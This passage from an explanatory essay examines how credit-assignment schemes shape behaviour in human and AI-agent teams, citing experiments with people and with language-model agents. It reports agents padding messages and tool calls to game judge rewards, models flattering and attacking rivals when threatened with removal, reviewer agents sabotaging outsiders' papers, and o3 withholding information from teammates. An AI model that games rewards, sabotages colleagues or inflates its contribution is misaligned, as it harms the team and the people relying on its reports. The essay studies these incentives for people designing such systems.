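Here r_perf is success at the task, r_parallel rewards genuine time savings from working in parallel, and r_finish rewards sub-agents for finishing what they start. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. The bonuses encourage the coordinator to try delegating early in training, but by the end it gains from delegating only if that improves the result. Moonshot hasn't published the exact schedule, so others can't easily check how well this works.

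### Padding the record

Agents can also try to gain credit by adding messages instead of members. According to Zhang, models whose messages earn credit from a judge may write more or longer ones to collect partial credit. Suppose two agents each send five useful messages, a judge gives each message 0.8 points, and the team divides credit in proportion to points. Each agent has 4 points and gets half the credit. If one of them adds ten nearly empty messages that earn 0.2 points each, it has 6 of the 10 points and gets 60% of the credit.

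Scoring each agent by its average message would reverse the incentive. The padded agent's average would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, but an agent would also lose by sending a useful routine message that scores below its average. Yang and colleagues proposed a better solution, in which the team's results determine each agent's share and the judge only divides that share among the agent's messages. An agent then can't increase its total by sending more messages.

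Zhang describes the same failure in tool use, where rewarding successful calls leads a model to make redundant ones. Some training methods avoid this by making the reward for a call depend on whether the task succeeded. A judge from the same model family as the agents it scores may be harder to fix, since training can make both drift towards the same mistakes.

Another defence is to hide the scores from the agents. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) does this, calculating each agent's contribution using Shapley values or, when the agents communicate and their outputs depend on who else is present, an AI judge that reads the conversation. Hiding the scores may stop a model from adjusting its behaviour within a task, but it offers little protection in training, which works whether or not the model sees its reward.

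Vendors that charge by the token can also encourage padding, since this pricing rewards wordiness. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, argue that this concern is greater with AI agents because much of their work, such as changing background files, is hard for a client to monitor. They also expect some agents to exaggerate their expertise to win work. Their position paper includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how often either happens.

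### Claims about one's own part

Some teams ask members what they contributed. People tend to overstate their share, even when they have little to gain. UCLA Anderson Review's *Collaboration's Downside* describes an experiment at a Chicago museum in which more than 325 visitors, in teams of three or six, squeezed a hand-grip as often as they could in a minute. Each visitor then privately estimated their own share of the team's total. The estimates added up to an average of 104% in teams of three and 114% in teams of six.

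Married people also claim too much responsibility for starting arguments, so vanity can't fully explain why people overstate their part. Spouses remember their own actions better than their partner's. Asking people to think about each teammate first makes estimates of their own share more accurate, but it can also cause resentment. In a survey of academic co-authors who had done this exercise, those who believed they had done a lot rated their interest in working with the same people again at 4.67 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.53 for those who claimed less.

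AI agents seem to have a weaker version of this bias. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, paired 800 agents built on Llama-3.3-70B in a game about foraging near a predator. Each agent chose how much risk to take, the pair went to the midpoint of their choices, and they shared the outcome equally. Each agent then divided the credit for a success or the blame for a failure between itself and its partner, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the share of credit agents claimed was 0.031 higher than the share of blame they accepted. The difference was 0.081 for people who had played the same game.

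Claims did not affect payoffs in this game, so the result does not show how far an agent would exaggerate if doing so raised its payoff. The result also comes from a single, older model. Okada and colleagues found little connection between what agents said about responsibility and how they adapted to their partners, and they advise against relying on such statements for oversight.

Agents can also appear to shift blame without trying to protect their own side. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) examined chains of AI agents in which a fault introduced at one point passed down the line. In chains divided among three companies, agents built on a GPT model correctly traced 13.4% of faults that began in their own company and 44.3% of those that began elsewhere. The fault's position in the chain, rather than a bias toward their own company, seems to explain this gap. In chains without company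 boundaries, accuracy ranged from 5.4% to 97.7% depending only on where the fault entered, and agents at matching positions did about equally well with and without boundaries. An agent at the point where the fault enters sees it arrive with the incoming material, so it blames an earlier agent.

Ratings by other agents may be more accurate than self-ratings. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 AI agents scored their own and one another's answers. On a truthfulness test, peer scores matched actual accuracy more closely than self-ratings did. Peer scores also changed when agents could see whose answer they were judging, so it is best to hide names from raters. An agent that competes with the colleague it rates also has a reason to mark that colleague down.

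A team that pays according to self-reports has to scale the claims down when they add up to more than the total, which rewards whoever exaggerates most. If the worker honestly claims 55 of the 100 cases and the vendor claims 80, scaling credits the worker with 41 cases and the vendor with 59.

### When only the rank counts

Rewarding members for their rank gives them a direct reason to weaken one another. Suppose two workers compete for a $100 bonus, and a worker's chance of winning rises by 2 percentage points for each case they lead by. A one-case lead is then worth $2, whether the worker gets it by solving another case or by spoiling one of the colleague's. If the worker values the effort of solving a case at $0.50 and the effort of spoiling one at $1.50, the worker gains from doing either. If both workers solve and spoil cases equally, neither gets ahead and the team loses the spoiled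 cases.

The economist Edward Lazear argued in 1989 that employers should reduce pay differences between workers who can harm one another's output. In the example, cutting the bonus to $50 makes a one-case lead worth $1, which still justifies the effort of solving a case but no longer justifies the greater effort of spoiling one. If sabotage took less effort than honest work, the smaller bonus would stop the honest work but not the sabotage.

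An experiment with cookies, which UCLA Anderson Review also describes, changed the credit rule while keeping the task the same. More than 90 students, in groups of six, each baked chocolate chip cookies for a panel to judge. Some competed individually within their group for a chance at $100, while others received their group's average score and competed against other groups. Each student decided alone how much to take from a limited supply of premium chocolate that the group had to share:

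| Premium chocolate taken, in ounces | Individual competition | Group score |
|---|---|---|
| Thought only about their own share first | 2.55 | 2.26 |
| Thought about the other students first | 3.01 | 1.62 |

Thinking about the others made students take more of the scarce ingredients when they were competing and less when they shared a score. In the competitive groups, students who thought about the others considered a smaller share fair but took more, apparently because they expected the others to be greedy. Each condition had about two dozen students, so the exact amounts are uncertain. Taking scarce ingredients is milder than ruining somebody's cookies, though it harms rivals in a similar way.

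Language models also behave badly under rank-based reward, at least when their instructions emphasise it. *The Hunger Game Debate* compared ordinary debates among four models with debates in which the models were told that only one could win and the losers would be removed from the platform. On persuasive essays, a combined score for exaggerated self-praise, personal attacks, inflammatory language and flattery rose from 0.27 to 1.18, while a measure of factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26. On questions with a definite answer, the same combined score rose only from 0.07 to 0.19.

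Adding a neutral judge that commented on the quality of each proposal reduced the essay score to 0.71, but the share of correct responses to the questions with definite answers fell from 20% to 10%. The instructions combined a contest with a threat of removal, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of an ordinary bonus for first place.

A saboteur also gains less when there are more competitors. In the simulated conference in *When Reviews Gate Access*, a reviewer who pushes a rival's paper below the cut-off frees one place, but any of the rejected papers may take it. If 50 rejected papers are equally likely to benefit and the reviewer wrote one of them, the sabotage raises the reviewer's expected acceptances by only 0.02. For a ring of five allies with one such paper each, the combined gain is 0.10. But in a contest between two teammates, the saboteur gets the entire benefit, so ranking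 members within a small team is especially risky.

Sabotage becomes more attractive when a member's current rank affects its later opportunities. In a version of the simulation where agents followed a payoff formula instead of using a language model, they sabotaged rivals in 10% of their chances when everyone could submit the same number of papers, and in 61% when low scores reduced the number an author could submit later. An employer who gives next year's computing budget to this year's top-ranked agents creates a similar incentive.

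Payoffs don't fully explain the language models' sabotage. The researchers told ring members to count only their own acceptances, so members no longer had a reason to sabotage outsiders more than other reviewers did. Members running on DeepSeek still sabotaged outsiders in 39% of their chances, compared with 12% for reviewers outside the rings. For a Qwen model, the figures were 26% and 15%. Just telling agents that they belong to a group may therefore make them treat outsiders worse.

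### Withholding help that costs nothing

AI agents sometimes fail to help even when they have no rank to protect. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model 20 rounds to complete tasks that required information held by other agents. Each agent earned money only from its own tasks. Sharing information cost nothing, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

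To find out why groups fell short, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, agents mainly had to answer them. When software answered all the requests, agents had only to ask and to submit finished tasks. The table shows the tasks completed as a percentage of what perfect cooperation would achieve. The last column applies the reported effect of paying the sender $1,000 for each piece of information shared, a tenth of the value of a task:

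| Model | Normal | Requests automated | Answers automated | Sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 49% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 67% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 80% |

The OpenAI models did well when they didn't have to help anyone and badly when helping was their main job. About 39% of o3's recorded private reasoning mentioned withholding information or using it to bargain, although the game had no market. The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to help is weaker. It answered about 95% of requests in the normal game, so its collapse when software made the requests may have had another cause. All these models date from 2025.

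Hiding the other agents' revenues raised o3's output by 22% and GPT-5-mini's by 49%, perhaps because these two models stopped treating teammates as competitors. It reduced Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%. Agents can inflate the sharing bonus because it pays for messages sent, and some models began sending information nobody had requested. The game cancelled duplicate transfers, so agents could not collect the bonus repeatedly for the same piece of information.

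### Workers who could teach the system

A worker can weaken an AI system too. Suppose the worker omits from the help articles everything that only experienced staff know. The AI system alone then solves 10 cases instead of 30, and the team solves 95 instead of 100. If the desk measures the AI system's solo result again, the worker's difference reward rises from 70 to 95 − 10 = 85, and their Shapley value rises from 55 to 62.5. If the desk keeps the old solo result of 30, the difference reward falls to 65. Under a common reward or a people-only rule, the worker's credit falls from 100 to 95.

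Those rules don't remove a worker's fear of replacement. If the desk plans to dismiss the worker once the AI system can solve 60 cases alone, the worker may lose their job by writing better articles, regardless of how the articles affect this week's credit. Promising continued employment, or a lasting payment for cases solved with the worker's articles, would address that fear more directly than changing how the desk divides the weekly result.

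Evidence that workers do this is harder to find than evidence that they have an incentive to. The large experiments with people and AI systems by Wang and colleagues and by Ju and Aral weren't designed to detect it. Surveys in which workers admit to undermining AI need careful reading, particularly if the company behind them sells AI software or training. A survey that counts refusing to use a tool as sabotage will exaggerate the problem, because someone who avoids an unreliable tool may be protecting the team's result. A direct test would randomly vary whether workers share in the AI system's success and then compare the quality of the articles they write for it.
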